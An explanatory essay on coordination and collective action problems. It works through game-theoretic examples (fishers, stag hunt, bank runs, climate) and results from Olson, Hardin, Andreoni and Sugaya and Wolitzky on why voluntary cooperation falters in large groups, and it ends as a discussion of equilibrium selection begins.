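# Coordination problems at scale and the limits of individual action

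## What a coordination problem is, and the case against relying on individual action

A coordination problem arises when people, firms or states choose separately and end up with a result that is worse for all of them than one they could have reached together. Climate change is the standard example. Each country benefits from burning its own fossil fuel, but the warming spreads over the whole world, and no country can stop it by cutting only its own emissions. Overfishing and bank runs have a similar structure.

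Many economists, philosophers and campaigners conclude that private good conduct cannot solve coordination problems. They think these problems need institutions, meaning rules with some means of upholding them, such as a law, a tax, a treaty or a village's limits on fishing. How well this conclusion holds depends on the kind of problem, because coordination fails for different reasons.

In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Free Rider Problem*, Garrett Cullity reserves "coordination problem" for cases where people fail to coordinate only because they lack information, such as when two friends agree to meet at "the cathedral" and go to different ones. He calls cases where interests conflict collective action problems. Other writers use "coordination problem" for both, and this wider sense suits climate change, where countries have conflicting interests and also distrust one another.

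### Two small games

Game theory is the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose. A game theorist lists the players (whoever has a choice to make, such as a person, company or government), each player's options, and the payoffs, which are numbers representing how good each outcome is for each player.

Two fishers, Anna and Ben, share a lake. Each can fish lightly, which lets the stock recover, or heavily. *The Stag Hunt*, by the philosopher Brian Skyrms (2001), gives the payoffs below for the Prisoner's Dilemma, the best-known game of this type. Anna's payoff comes first in each pair.

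| | Ben fishes lightly | Ben fishes heavily |
|---|---|---|
| **Anna fishes lightly** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **Anna fishes heavily** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

If Ben fishes lightly, Anna gets 3 by fishing lightly and 4 by fishing heavily. If Ben fishes heavily, she gets 1 by fishing lightly and 2 by fishing heavily. Anna does better by fishing heavily whatever Ben does, and the same is true for Ben, so both fish heavily and get 2, although both would get 3 if they fished lightly. Fishing heavily is the game's only Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which nobody can gain by changing only their own. A coordination problem like this one, in which each person gains by not cooperating whatever the others do, is called a social dilemma.

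Trust does not solve the fishers' problem. Suppose Anna and Ben agree to fish lightly and each fully believes the other. If Anna expects Ben to keep his word, she can get 4 by fishing heavily. Letting Ben wait until he has seen Anna fish lightly does not help either, as Don Ross shows for the same kind of game in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory*. Ben would then choose between 3 for fishing lightly and 4 for fishing heavily, and take the 4. Anna can work this out beforehand, so she fishes heavily from the start.

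Skyrms's other game comes from Rousseau's story about hunters. A hunter can catch a hare alone, but it takes two to bring down a stag, and a share of the stag is worth more than a hare.

| | Ben hunts stag | Ben hunts hare |
|---|---|---|
| **Anna hunts stag** | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| **Anna hunts hare** | 3, 0 | 3, 3 |

Here Anna's best choice depends on Ben's. If he hunts stag, she gets 4 by joining him and 3 by hunting hare, so she should join him. If he hunts hare, she should too. Both hunting stag and both hunting hare are Nash equilibria, and a game like this, in which each player wants to cooperate if enough others do, is called a coordination game. Once each expects the other to hunt stag, neither gains by switching, but they may never come to expect it. Anna does better hunting stag only if she thinks the chance that Ben will join her is above three in four (4 times the chance must exceed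 3). At even odds, hunting stag gets her 2 on average, so she hunts hare. She knows all the payoffs but not what Ben will do, which economists call strategic uncertainty. If both hunt hare, the result is a coordination failure, meaning that the group has settled into a stable outcome that is worse than another stable outcome it could have reached.

Repetition can turn a prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt. Suppose that Anna and Ben fish season after season, and that after each season there is a 60% chance of another. Each can fish heavily throughout, or follow a conditional plan of fishing lightly until the other fishes heavily, then fishing heavily ever after. If both follow the conditional plan, each gets 3 a season over an expected two and a half seasons, or 7.5. Someone who always fishes heavily against a conditional partner gets 4 in the first season and 2 in each later one, for an expected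 total of 7. So always fishing heavily is no longer the better choice against a conditional partner. It is still the better choice against someone who does the same, since two constant heavy fishers get 5 each, while a conditional fisher who meets one gets only 4. Skyrms concludes that the fishers still need some trust in each other, but that in a stag hunt this trust gives them a reason to fish lightly.

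### The lake, the bank and the climate

Much of the literature on social dilemmas concerns public goods, which everyone can enjoy whether or not they contributed, such as street lighting, national defence or a stable climate. Free riding is enjoying such a good while leaving others to provide it. Cullity names the conditions that invite free riding: what each person gets depends mainly on what others contribute, a contributor gives up more than their contribution brings back to them, and one person's decision hardly affects anyone else's. Fish in a lake meet these conditions too, but they are not a pure public good, because a fish that Anna lands is a fish that Ben cannot have.

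The incentive can also depend on how many others already contribute. In Cullity's example, someone may avoid paying for a police force that millions of people fund, yet join a local patrol if there is no police force, because his taking part would then make him noticeably safer. This is a free rider problem but not a strict social dilemma, since not contributing is not the better choice in every case.

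A bank run is a coordination problem like the stag hunt. *Bank Runs, Deposit Insurance, and Liquidity* (Diamond and Dybvig, 1983) introduced the standard model, and *Banks and Liquidity Creation* (Diamond, 2007) illustrates it with 100 depositors who put in $1 each. The bank invests the $100 in assets that double in value if held to the end but return only the original sum if sold early. It promises $1.28 to anyone who withdraws early. Suppose 25 people need their money early. The bank sells $32 of assets to pay them, the other $68 grows to $136, and the 75 who wait get about $1.81 each. Those 75 do better by waiting as long as they expect one another to wait. But if 79 people withdraw early, the bank owes them $101.12 and has only $100, so those who waited get nothing. Waiting and running are both Nash equilibria, and running becomes the better choice once depositors expect more than about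 56% of the group to withdraw early.

A bank run can move very fast. Depositors withdrew more than $40 billion from Silicon Valley Bank on March 9, 2023, according to the Federal Reserve's *Key Takeaways*, and the bank's managers expected another $100 billion to go the next day, when the state regulator closed it. The bank also had serious weaknesses in how it managed its interest-rate and liquidity risks, so the run was not purely a failure of confidence. When a run is purely a failure of confidence, an institution can solve the problem almost entirely by changing what people expect. Diamond and Dybvig showed that government deposit insurance can rule out such a run, because a depositor whose money is safe whatever the others do has no reason to rush to withdraw it.

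Among countries, climate change looks more like the lake. The Council on Foreign Relations' *How Climate Change is a Collective Action Problem* describes the worry that one country will keep emitting while benefiting from everyone else's cuts, which makes the others less willing to cut. It also notes that some of the countries that emit least suffer most, and that countries differ in their past emissions and in what cuts would cost them. A table with equal payoffs leaves out these differences.

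Cullity argues that a nation lasts long enough to suffer from its own emissions, but that old and rich people alive today mostly will not, because the harm falls on the young and on the poor of the future. A whole generation of emitters may therefore be no worse off for having emitted. In that case they are harming people who have no say, and are not in a social dilemma with one another. Cullity calls this worse than a free rider problem, and it weakens any appeal to the present generation's common interest, whether for private restraint or for a tax.

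### From Hume's meadow to Hardin's pasture

The idea that voluntary cooperation fails in large groups is old. In *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40), the Scottish philosopher David Hume imagined two neighbours who want to drain a meadow they own in common. They can agree easily, because each knows the other's mind and sees that the whole project will fail if he doesn't do his part. Hume thought a thousand people could not do it, because they would struggle to agree on so complicated a plan and struggle even more to carry it out, while each looked for an excuse to leave the expense to the rest.

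Skyrms reads the meadow as a stag hunt with many hunters, and Cullity reads it as a free rider problem. The passage supports both readings. With two neighbours, neither can shirk without losing the meadow, as in the stag hunt. With a thousand, one person's absence no longer ruins the work, so people are tempted to stay at home, and planning is difficult as well. The larger group's problem is therefore closer to the lake example.

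Hume's remedy was government. He traced the problem to a general human weakness, that people prefer what is near to what is remote, and he did not think they could cure themselves of it. "All they can do is to change their situation," he wrote, by giving a few magistrates an immediate interest in seeing the common work done. He thought bridges and harbours got built this way. But he also thought that small societies with few possessions could live in peace without government, at least for a time.

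Mancur Olson, an American economist, turned Hume's remark about numbers into a general theory of groups in 1965. The best-known version is Hardin's *The Tragedy of the Commons* (1968), which describes a pasture open to all. A herdsman who adds an animal keeps the whole gain, close to +1, but bears only a fraction of the −1 of damage from overgrazing, which all the herdsmen share. So he and the others keep adding animals until they ruin the pasture. The same reasoning applies in reverse to pollution, because a factory's share of the harm from its waste is smaller than the cost of cleaning the waste up.

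Hardin, a biologist, had no confidence in appeals to conscience, and he thought voluntary taxes would favour people without one. He accepted private ownership for the pasture, even though he considered inherited property unjust. Air cannot be fenced, so for pollution he wanted laws or taxes that make treating waste cheaper than dumping it. He called this "mutual coercion, mutually agreed upon" and gave the example of parking meters, which let anyone park but charge more for longer stays. His argument depends heavily on the pasture being "open to all". His herdsmen have no rules and apparently never talk to one another, whereas the political scientist Elinor Ostrom later studied real communities that had made their own rules for such resources.

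### The argument in steps

With Hume, Olson and Hardin behind it, the case against relying on individual action runs roughly as follows.

1. The outcome depends on the choices of very many actors.
2. Each actor's own contribution either has a negligible effect or costs that actor more than it returns to them.
3. So if everyone chooses separately, voluntary contributions will fall short of what would be best for all.
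4. An institution can change the payoffs, or people's expectations of one another, so that contributing becomes worthwhile for each.
5. So effort should go into institutions, and not into urging people to act well on their own.

The case against relying on individual action depends mostly on the claim about each actor's contribution, which combines two different ideas. One is that a single person's emissions make no significant difference to anyone. The other is that they do make a difference, but nearly all of it falls on other people, so a person who cuts emissions loses more than they gain, though the benefit to the world may far outweigh that loss. This second idea is a reason not to act only for a selfish person, and it may be a reason to act for someone who cares about strangers.

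The predicted shortfall also depends on the assumption that people attend chiefly to their own payoffs. Cullity points out that real people are neither perfectly rational nor wholly self-interested. Many want to think well of themselves and to have others think well of them, which makes cooperation easier. They also hate contributing while others free-ride, and this can stop them from contributing even when it would benefit them. Experiments are needed to find out which motive is stronger in groups of different sizes.

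Institutions work in different ways: Hardin's fence removes an option, a fine or a tax changes what an option costs, and deposit insurance eases depositors' fear that others will withdraw their money. All of them take resources or effort. Cullity notes that a community that pays for inspectors and penalties has replaced a severe free rider problem with a milder one, because it still spends resources on enforcement that it wouldn't need if everyone contributed willingly. The free rider problem also recurs in creating the rule, since somebody has to campaign and vote for it and each supporter can leave that work to others. This is called second-order free riding.

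The final step compares two uses of effort, changing rules and changing behaviour directly. It does not follow from the earlier steps, because a person might do both with little extra effort. It needs some evidence that changing rules achieves more, or that work on one gets in the way of work on the other. The behavioural scientists Nick Chater and George Loewenstein have argued along these lines about their own field's emphasis on nudging individuals. For climate policy, it is also uncertain whether free riding between countries is the main obstacle. Some political scientists put more weight on distributive conflict within each country, between those who gain from a policy and those who lose by it.

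### What "individual action" can mean

People on both sides of this debate often use "individual action" for three different activities. A person can change what they consume, by flying less, eating less meat or buying an electric car. They can act politically, by voting, ringing a representative or joining a campaign. They can also set an example that others may copy. The argument above applies differently to each.

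The case against relying on individual action is strongest for private consumption, because skipping a flight has little effect beyond the emissions saved. Private consumption is also what people usually mean by individual action, and most of the criticism targets it. *Individualism, Structuralism, and Climate Change*, a 2021 essay by the philosophers Michael Brownstein, Daniel Kelly and Alex Madva on the Blog of the APA, describes the critics' complaint that a focus on green shopping is a distraction, and that industrial polluters created ideas such as the "personal carbon footprint" to shift responsibility away from their own conduct.

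Political action is also done by individuals, and one phone call is as small a part of the total as one skipped flight. But political action aims at a rule that binds everyone, including people who never called. The argument for institutions depends on some people doing this work, so it isn't a reason for individuals to do nothing. Brownstein, Kelly and Madva's main point is that structural and individual change support each other, and that the individual actions that matter most are those that help change structures. Structural change can also depend on individuals' support, since laws without popular backing can provoke enough resistance to undo them, as Prohibition did in the United States.

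A visible example works by changing what others expect, so its value depends on the game. In the stag hunt, a hunter who openly takes up his post may raise his partner's confidence above three in four, and then both do better. On the lake, an example doesn't change Ben's payoff of 4, so it can work only if Ben is a conditional cooperator, someone who contributes if others do, even at some cost to himself.

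A person's involvement in one of the three activities can also affect her involvement in the others. Someone who buys an electric car may start to see herself as a person who cares about the climate and then join a campaign, or she may feel that she has done her share. Brownstein, Kelly and Madva think the first response may well be more common, but they treat this as an empirical question.

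## Theory: why voluntary contributions fall short as groups grow

### A hundred people with 120 cents each

Economists often study voluntary contributions with the linear public goods game. Each member of a group starts with some money and chooses how much to keep and how much to put into a common fund. Every member then receives the same fraction of the whole fund, including members who put in nothing. This fraction is the marginal per-capita return, or what one contributor gets back from each unit he or she puts in. With N members, member i's payoff is

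payoff of i = (zᵢ − bᵢ) + α × (the sum of all N contributions)

where zᵢ is the money i starts with, bᵢ is i's contribution and α is the marginal per-capita return. The game is a social dilemma when α is below 1 and N times α is above 1. Each unit then returns less than a unit to the person who gives it but more than a unit to the group.

Weimann, Brosig-Koch and colleagues ran this game in the laboratory for *Public good provision by large groups* (2019). In groups of about 100, each person had 120 euro cents, and every cent given to the fund paid each member 0.04 cents. If all 100 keep their money, each has 120 cents. If all give, the fund holds 12,000 cents and each gets 480. Someone who keeps her 120 cents while the other 99 give gets 595.2, and someone who gives while the other 99 keep theirs gets 4.8. Giving the full 120 cents costs a member 115.2 cents whatever the others do, so the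 only Nash equilibrium is for everyone to keep everything. If the rest give nothing, at least 26 people must give their full 120 cents for contributors to do better than if nobody had given. With 26, each contributor gets 124.8 cents and everyone else gets 244.8.

Group size alone does not change the incentive in this game. With a return of α = 0.04, giving a cent costs the giver 0.96 of a cent whether the group has 30 members or 30 million. Group size matters if α falls as the group grows, and much of the dispute about large groups concerns when that happens.

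### Olson's large and small groups

Olson (1965), in *The Logic of Collective Action*, argued that people with a common interest will not necessarily act together to advance it, even if they are all rational and agree on the goal. Many social scientists had assumed that they would, much as one person acts in his own interest. Olson compared such a group with the firms in a competitive industry. They would all gain from a higher price, and each could help to raise it by producing less, but no single firm's output visibly affects the price. So each firm produces the amount that maximizes its own profit, and the price falls. The firms face the same problem if they want to lobby for a tariff, because a firm that pays for the lobbying gets only a small share of the benefit and would get that share even if it paid nothing.

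Olson argued that in a large organisation nobody notices one missing subscription, so others will not stop paying because one member does. A sensible member therefore has no reason to pay just to keep others paying. Olson also wrote that no major modern state had managed to fund itself through voluntary contributions, even though states can appeal to patriotism and provide services that everyone needs.

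Olson argued that a member of a small group will provide a good alone if his own gain exceeds the full cost. One of his examples is property owners who lobby for a tax rebate. Suppose a campaign costs $10,000 and saves them $100,000 in total. With five equal owners, each saves $20,000, so any one of them would gain by paying for the whole campaign. Olson called this a privileged group. With 20 owners, each saves $5,000. Nobody will pay alone, but each will notice if another stops paying, and the campaign may or may not happen. This is an intermediate group. With 1,000 owners, each saves $100 and nobody notices who pays. Olson called this a latent group because its power to act stays unused.

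Unequal groups do better. If one owner has a large estate and would get 15% of the savings, he gains by paying the $10,000 himself, and the cottage owners pay nothing. Olson called this the "exploitation" of the great by the small, and thought it could help explain why large countries pay disproportionate shares of the cost of the United Nations and NATO. Such a group still gets less than would be best for it, because the estate owner stops spending when his last dollar saves him only a dollar, although it saves the group almost seven.

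Olson gave three reasons why larger groups fall further short. Each member gets a smaller share of the benefit, a few members are less likely to gain enough to bear the cost themselves, and organising more people costs more. His remedy for latent groups was the selective incentive, a reward or penalty given to individuals according to whether they contributed. Taxes and compulsory union membership are penalties of this kind. An association can also sell its members something that outsiders cannot have, and Olson thought the big lobbies drew most of their support from such sales rather than from their success in lobbying.

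### When numbers help

Olson's first reason holds only if each member's benefit shrinks as others join. Oliver and Marwell (1988), in *The Paradox of Group Size in Collective Action*, argue that for many goods the benefit does not shrink. They begin with evidence that does not fit Olson's theory. In studies of American riots and campus protests in the 1960s, population size was the best predictor of collective action, and larger populations produced more of it.

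Their explanation is jointness of supply, which a good has when it costs the same however many people use it. Computer terminals shared by a university department don't have it. A $500 terminal improves each member's access only a tenth as much in a department of 100 as in a department of ten, so a member would have to value access ten times as highly to buy one. Olson's argument works for goods like these. But a bridge, or a tax loophole won by lobbying, costs about the same for ten beneficiaries as for a thousand, so a member who would pay for it in a small group has just as much reason to pay in a large one.

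A larger group can then have an advantage, because it is more likely to include someone who cares enough and has the money. Oliver and Marwell illustrate this with the fee for connecting a university's computers to an early international network. If one user in 100 is willing and able to pay the whole fee, the chance that a site with n users has at least one such person is 1 − 0.99ⁿ. That is about 10% for ten users, more than 60% for 100, and nearly 100% for 1,000.

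A larger group may even need fewer contributors. Suppose users are chipping in for a $125 software package and the average user will give $5. If everyone will give exactly $5, it takes 25 people to cover the cost. If the amounts vary around $5 with a standard deviation of $1, the 20 most generous users can cover it in a group of 100, the 17 most generous in a group of 1,000, and the 16 most generous in a group of 10,000. This calculation ignores the difficulty of finding those people and getting them to act together.

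Olson partly anticipated this in a footnote, where he conceded that a large group might get a little of a very cheap good because one member could still gain by paying for all of it. He thought such cases trivial, and his empirical hypothesis was that the goods large groups want cost too much for one member to gain this way. Oliver and Marwell agree that nobody provides a good that costs more than anyone is willing or able to pay, but they attribute this to the cost, not to the number of people who would benefit.

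A stable climate is one of these expensive goods, so having more people does little to provide it directly, though it may do more for climate policy. Oliver and Marwell point out that the cost of cleaning up pollution rises roughly with the number of polluters, while the cost of winning a law that makes polluters clean up does not. A large public may therefore find it easier to pay for a campaign than for the clean-up itself. Among countries, however, Olson's first reason applies in full, because dividing the same world among more countries leaves each with a smaller share of the benefit. A country that suffers 1% of climate damage gets 1% of the benefit of its cuts. If it split into two equal halves, each would get half a percent of the benefit of its own cuts.

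### Giving in a large economy

The linear game is extreme because a contributor gains or loses the same amount on every cent. In most economic models of charity, people value a public good more when there is little of it, so some give even though others benefit. Suppose each person has $100, and her satisfaction is the amount she spends on herself multiplied by the total everyone gives to the public good. She then gives until her spending on herself equals that total, and gives nothing if others already give more than $100. If N people behave this way, together they give 100N/(N+1) dollars.

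| People | Each gives | Total given | Total that would be best for them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $50 | $50 | $50 |
| 9 | $10 | $90 | $450 |
| 99 | $1 | $99 | $4,950 |

The total rises with group size but never reaches $100, while the best total grows by $50 with each new person. Olson had concluded that larger groups would provide less in absolute terms as well as fall further below the best amount. Chamberlin (1974), in *Provision of Collective Goods As a Function of Group Size*, separated these two claims and showed that the absolute amount depends on two effects. When others give, a person is in effect richer because she enjoys a good she did not pay for, and she spends some of that gain on more of the good. Congestion works the other way because newcomers use up part of what there is. The total rises with group size for goods that newcomers can enjoy without leaving less for others,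 and falls for goods that they must divide, such as the higher price that a group of sellers gets by restricting output.

Bergstrom, Blume and Varian (1986), in *On the private provision of public goods*, proved that a broad class of such models has exactly one Nash equilibrium, so the shortfall does not come from a group settling on the wrong equilibrium. They also proved that a small transfer of wealth among people who are already giving leaves total contributions unchanged. With two people in the example above, Anna and Ben each give $33.33. If somebody takes $10 from Anna and hands it to Ben, Anna gives $23.33 and Ben gives $43.33, and both spend as much on themselves as before.

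The same reasoning applies to a small tax. If a government takes $10 each from Anna and Ben and spends it on the good, each gives $10 less and nothing changes. A tax has an effect only when it takes more than people were giving or reaches people who gave nothing. In a group of two, that means a tax of more than $33.33 each. In a group of 99, where each was giving $1, any tax over $1 each is large enough, and a tax of $50 each brings the group to its best total of $4,950. So in this example, voluntary gifts and taxes are close substitutes in small groups, but in large groups each person gives very little for a tax to displace.

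When incomes are unequal, poorer people may give nothing. Suppose that 50 people have $100 and 50 have $120. The richer 50 give about $118 between them, and since that is more than $100, the poorer 50 give nothing. If incomes are spread more widely, people further up the income scale also give nothing. *Privately provided public goods in a large economy* (Andreoni, 1988) proves that the fraction of people who give shrinks to zero as the economy grows.

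### Bargaining when each person's value is private

People could also try to agree on a contract that binds them all to pay. The Coase theorem holds that bargaining will lead them to the efficient outcome. Mailath and Postlewaite's *Asymmetric Information Bargaining Problems with Many Agents* (1990) studies a yes-or-no decision that needs everyone's agreement, where each person alone knows how much a yes is worth to him. It proves that when these values are independent of one another, the probability that the group reaches an efficient yes goes to zero as the number of people grows. In one of its examples, everyone knows that a yes is efficient and the group still almost never reaches it.

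A village is deciding on a drainage scheme that costs 4 per head. Each villager has an independent, even chance of valuing the scheme at 10 or at nothing. The average value is about 5, so a large village should almost certainly build it. But a villager who values it at nothing will veto any charge, and one who values it at 10 can claim to value it at nothing. Only the risk that his answer will sink the scheme discourages him from doing so. If his answer changes the chance of building by one percentage point, the most the village can charge him for an honest answer is 10 × 0.01, or 0.1. As the village grows, each answer has less effect on the decision, so the amount the village can collect per head falls towards zero while the cost stays at 4. A rule that made every answer decisive would not help, because the village would then build only if every villager valued the scheme at 10, which is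 very unlikely in a large village.

This argument follows a short proof in *A Few Bad Apples Spoil the Barrel* (Sugaya and Wolitzky, 2020), which also covers many cases where people's values are correlated. Both proofs assume that the cost per head stays the same as the group grows, so they do not apply to a bridge with a fixed cost, whose cost per head falls towards zero. They also depend on the veto. Without it, a village that can tax everyone 4 after a majority vote gets its drains, but the villagers who value them at nothing are each 4 worse off.

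### Playing again and again

All these results concern a single decision. The fishers in the lake example could do better by meeting season after season, and the folk theorem generalises this. As Sugaya and Wolitzky describe the theorem, rational players in a group of any size can cooperate if they are patient enough and know enough about one another's past behaviour. Patience is measured by the discount factor δ, the weight a player puts on the next round's payoff compared with this round's. δ can also stand for the chance that there will be a next round, which was 60% for the fishers. Cooperation can therefore be an equilibrium, but refusing to cooperate is usually one too.

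With perfect information, cooperation in the hundred-person game requires little patience. Suppose everyone gives until someone fails to, after which nobody gives again. A member who keeps her money gains 115.2 cents once and then loses 360 cents in every later round, so giving is the better choice if δ is above about 0.24. For a group of eight with a return of 0.25, δ must be above about 0.43, so in this comparison cooperation is easier to sustain in the larger group.

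In *Cooperation in Large Societies*, Wolitzky (2022) explains why such results mislead for large groups. The usual proofs hold the number of players fixed and let δ approach 1, but in a large society people may be patient, but not relative to the size of the group. Classical models also tend to assume that everyone is rational and acts on the same public information, and neither is likely among thousands of people.

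Mistakes alone are enough to break the hundred-person arrangement. Suppose everyone means to give, but each member independently has a 1% chance of failing to in any round. Then at least one member fails in 63% of rounds, and cooperation soon collapses although nobody has cheated. In a group of 1,000, somebody fails in all but about four rounds in 100,000. A signal that shows only whether anyone failed is then almost always on, whether or not a particular member cheats, so it gives that member almost no reason to contribute.

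### How much a group must know

Sugaya and Wolitzky (2026), in *Repeated Games with Many Players*, worked out how much information a group needs when such independent mistakes are possible. Their result depends on the ratio (1 − δ)N/C.

1 − δ measures impatience. If δ is the chance of another round, then 1/(1 − δ) is the number of rounds the players can expect, which was two and a half for the fishers. N is the number of players. C is the channel capacity of the group's monitoring, a term from information theory for the most that the evidence from one round can reduce uncertainty about what all the members did. A signal that shows only whether anyone failed to give has a capacity of at most one bit, while an accurate list of who gave can have a capacity of N bits. The ratio compares impatience with C/N, the amount of evidence per member.

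When the ratio is very large, cooperation is impossible. More exactly, Sugaya and Wolitzky prove that in every Nash equilibrium

average gain from cheating ≤ √( δ/(1 − δ) × C/N ) × κ × ū

Here ū is the difference between a player's best and worst payoffs in a round, and κ is a constant that depends on how often people make mistakes. In a group that requires real sacrifices, each member could gain by cheating in the current round. The inequality limits how large that gain can be, on average, while the group can still hold members to the plan. If C/N falls towards zero while the players' patience stays the same, the limit also falls towards zero, and members do roughly what they would do if they met only once.

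The inequality is useful for showing how the limit changes with group size. C and N enter only as C/N, so a group ten times as large needs ten times as much evidence to keep the same limit. The inequality does not give a size at which groups fail. With a 1% chance of mistakes, κ is about 139. For 100 members, one bit of evidence per round and a δ of 0.9, the limit is about 35 times the whole range of payoffs, so it rules out nothing.

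Whether a group gets that evidence depends on what it can observe. If members see only one total, such as the market price or how heavily everyone together is fishing a lake, C stays roughly constant as the group grows, and the number of rounds they can expect must grow at least in proportion to N to compensate. If there is a separate signal about each member, as with ratings on eBay, C grows along with N and size is no obstacle in itself. A measurement of carbon dioxide in the air is a single total, so countries can learn very little from it about which of them has kept a promise. Separate figures for each country's emissions are more like the eBay ratings.

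A group does not have to watch everybody all the time. Sugaya and Wolitzky show that random audits are close to the best use of limited evidence. Suppose the group checks each member with 10% probability in each round and publishes the results. That takes about ten checks among 100 members and 100 checks among 1,000, so the evidence per member is the same. A member of the hundred-person group saves 115.2 cents by keeping her money, so the group can deter her if getting caught would cost her alone a little more than 1,152 cents in the future.

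For audits of this kind they prove that cooperation is possible if (1 − δ)N log N/C goes to zero. This is the same ratio multiplied by log N, which grows slowly (the natural logarithm is about 4.6 for 100 people and 13.8 for a million). The extra factor comes from the way the proof works. Members build up records over a long block of rounds, and one unusually good or bad record can disrupt the whole block. Larger groups are more likely to include a member with such a record, so they need longer blocks.

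Punishing everyone together works far worse. Suppose a group has 1,000 members who each fail to give by mistake 10% of the time, so that about 900 give in a normal round, and the group punishes everybody whenever fewer than 880 give. One member's cheating pushes the total below 880 in only about one round in 200, so to deter her the punishment must be about 200 times her gain from cheating. Bad luck alone also triggers the punishment in nearly two rounds in every 100, so a member who never cheats has an expected loss, in every round, of between three and four times the gain from cheating. Lowering the threshold to 850 almost eliminates false alarms, but it also makes her decision matter so rarely that the punishment must be millions of times her gain. A punishment that large is possible only if players are extraordinarily patient, and Sugaya and Wolitzky prove that 1/(1 − δ) would have to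 grow almost exponentially with N.

They read this as proof of Hume's point that, among a thousand neighbours, fear that the whole project will fail is not enough to make each one contribute. Their example of what works instead is the Federation of Quebec Maple Syrup Producers, a government-backed cartel of more than 7,000 producers. It monitors its members' sales, and those who break the rules can face searches, fines and eventually the loss of their farms. The communities that Elinor Ostrom studied also relied on monitoring and on penalties aimed at individual offenders.

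The limit applies to the average member, so it may not rule out cooperation in groups where only a few people are tempted to cheat. In one of Sugaya and Wolitzky's examples, a single seller deals with any number of buyers and only the seller can gain by cheating, so watching the seller is enough. If a few large emitters account for most of a problem, a group may likewise need much less evidence than its size suggests.

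Some people may also refuse to cooperate whatever happens. Theorists had shown that cooperation can survive among strangers who meet in random pairs if anyone who meets a cheat starts cheating everybody, since each player then fears setting off a collapse in cooperation. Sugaya and Wolitzky (2020) prove that this fails in large anonymous groups that probably contain some people who always cheat. Nearly everyone ends up cheating, however patient they are. Players who can recognise one another can do better by treating each partner according to that partner's own record, but they need more patience as the group grows because any two of them meet less often.

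### Motives and information

These proofs start from particular assumptions about what people want. Olson assumed that people weigh what their own contribution achieves, and he wrote that someone who tries to hold back a flood with a pail looks more like a crank than a saint. He did not assume that people care only about money, and he accepted that friendship or the wish for respect can make members of a small group contribute.

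Andreoni's result assumes that people care about others only through the total amount of the public good, so that a dollar from someone else is as good to them as a dollar of their own. Many people in large countries do give to charity, so Andreoni took the proof as evidence that this account of their motives is wrong, rather than concluding that charity must vanish in a large country. Bernheim (1986), in *On the Voluntary and Involuntary Provision of Public Goods*, also found that the assumption has untenable implications. In *Impure Altruism and Donations to Public Goods* (1990), Andreoni added a "warm glow", the satisfaction of having given something oneself. Other people's gifts cannot replace that satisfaction, so a person may keep giving however large the group becomes.

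Some people also give partly to make up for harm they do themselves, as buyers of carbon offsets do. *Voluntary Provision of Public Goods for Bads* (Kotchen, 2007) models this motive, and in the model the average gift does not fall to zero as the economy grows. Each newcomer adds harm as well as a possible donation, so if giving stopped, the public good would keep getting worse until people were willing to pay for it again. Some giving therefore continues, but it isn't necessarily sufficient.

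Motives like these may explain why laboratory groups of 100 gave well above zero when Weimann and colleagues tested Olson's prediction. But people still have an incentive to keep their money, and a person who enjoys giving may give far less than would be best for the group.

Assumptions about information matter as much. Mailath and Postlewaite's villages fail to fund the scheme because nobody can check what it is worth to each person, but a tax office that can observe land values or incomes has some evidence of this. Sugaya and Wolitzky's repeated-game result assumes that members' mistakes are independent. If one storm kept everybody from contributing at once, their inequality would no longer tighten as the group grew. They leave open how far the result holds when mistakes are only partly independent, and they call for experiments on whether penalties aimed at individuals outperform collective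 ones in large groups when information is scarce.

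## Theory: how a group gets stuck in an outcome nobody wants

The groups in the last section fall short because each member gains by holding back. In a stag hunt, nobody gains by holding back if the others take part, but a group can still fail if its members doubt that the others will. That doubt can grow with the size of the group, even if every new member is as willing to take part as the old ones.

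### The weakest link

Suppose that a village lies behind a sea dyke and each household looks after its own stretch. The sea comes in where the dyke is lowest, so the worst-kept stretch decides how safe everyone is. Economists call this a minimum-effort game, and van Huyck, Battalio and Beil (1990), in *Tacit Coordination Games, Strategic Uncertainty, and Coordination Failure*, ran well-known experiments with it. Each player i chooses an effort eᵢ, a whole number from 1 to 7, and

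payoff of i = a × (the lowest effort in the group) − b × eᵢ

where b is positive and smaller than a. Each player gains a when the lowest effort rises by one, and pays b for each unit of his own effort. With a = 2 and b = 1, every household gets 7 if all choose 7, and 1 if all choose 1.

Every common effort level is a Nash equilibrium. Suppose all the households choose 4, so each gets 4. A household that raises its effort to 5 gets only 3, because the extra effort lowers its payoff by 1 and the lowest effort is still 4. A household that drops to 3 also gets 3. Its reduced effort adds 1 to its payoff, but its own stretch is now the lowest, which subtracts 2. The same holds at every level as long as a exceeds b. The game therefore has seven equilibria, and everyone prefers the one at 7. Nobody can free-ride, since a household that does less exposes itself to flooding along with its neighbours.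 But if the others have all settled at 1, a household that moves to 7 on its own gets −5.

To see the effect of group size, suppose there are only two effort levels, 1 and 2. Low effort gives a payoff of 1 whatever the others do. High effort gives 2 if all the others choose it and 0 otherwise. So high effort is the better choice only if the chance that all the others choose it is above one half (in general, above b/a). Suppose each of the others independently chooses it with probability 0.95.

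| Group size | Chance that all the others choose high effort | How likely each other person must be to choose it before high effort pays |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.95 | above 50% |
| 15 | 0.49 | above 95.2% |
| 100 | 0.006 | above 99.3% |

The payoffs are the same in every row. Reducing the effort penalty b helps up to a point. If b were a tenth of a, a one-in-ten chance would be enough, so the group of 15 would choose high effort, but the group of 100 still would not.

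The results in the table depend heavily on the assumption that villagers choose independently. If they had all heard the same announcement and would either all believe it or all ignore it, the chance that everyone else chooses high effort could be 0.95 in a village of any size. Much of what helps large groups coordinate works by linking people's choices in this way.

### Which equilibrium to expect

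An equilibrium is payoff-dominant if it gives every player more than any other equilibrium. In the dyke game, this is the equilibrium where everyone chooses 7, and in the stag hunt, it is the one where both players hunt stag. Risk dominance, which the game theorists John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten introduced, accounts for doubt about what the other player will do. In a two-player game where both players have the same payoffs, the risk-dominant choice is the one that does better if the other player is equally likely to make either choice. In the stag hunt, that choice is to hunt hare. If a hare were worth only 1, hunting stag would be both payoff-dominant and risk-dominant.

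The usual methods for discarding implausible equilibria cannot single out one of the seven in the dyke game, because a player who departs alone from any of them does worse. Yet laboratory groups favour some equilibria over others, and Crawford (1991), in *An “Evolutionary” Interpretation of Van Huyck, Battalio, and Beil’s Experimental Results*, traced the pattern to strategic uncertainty.

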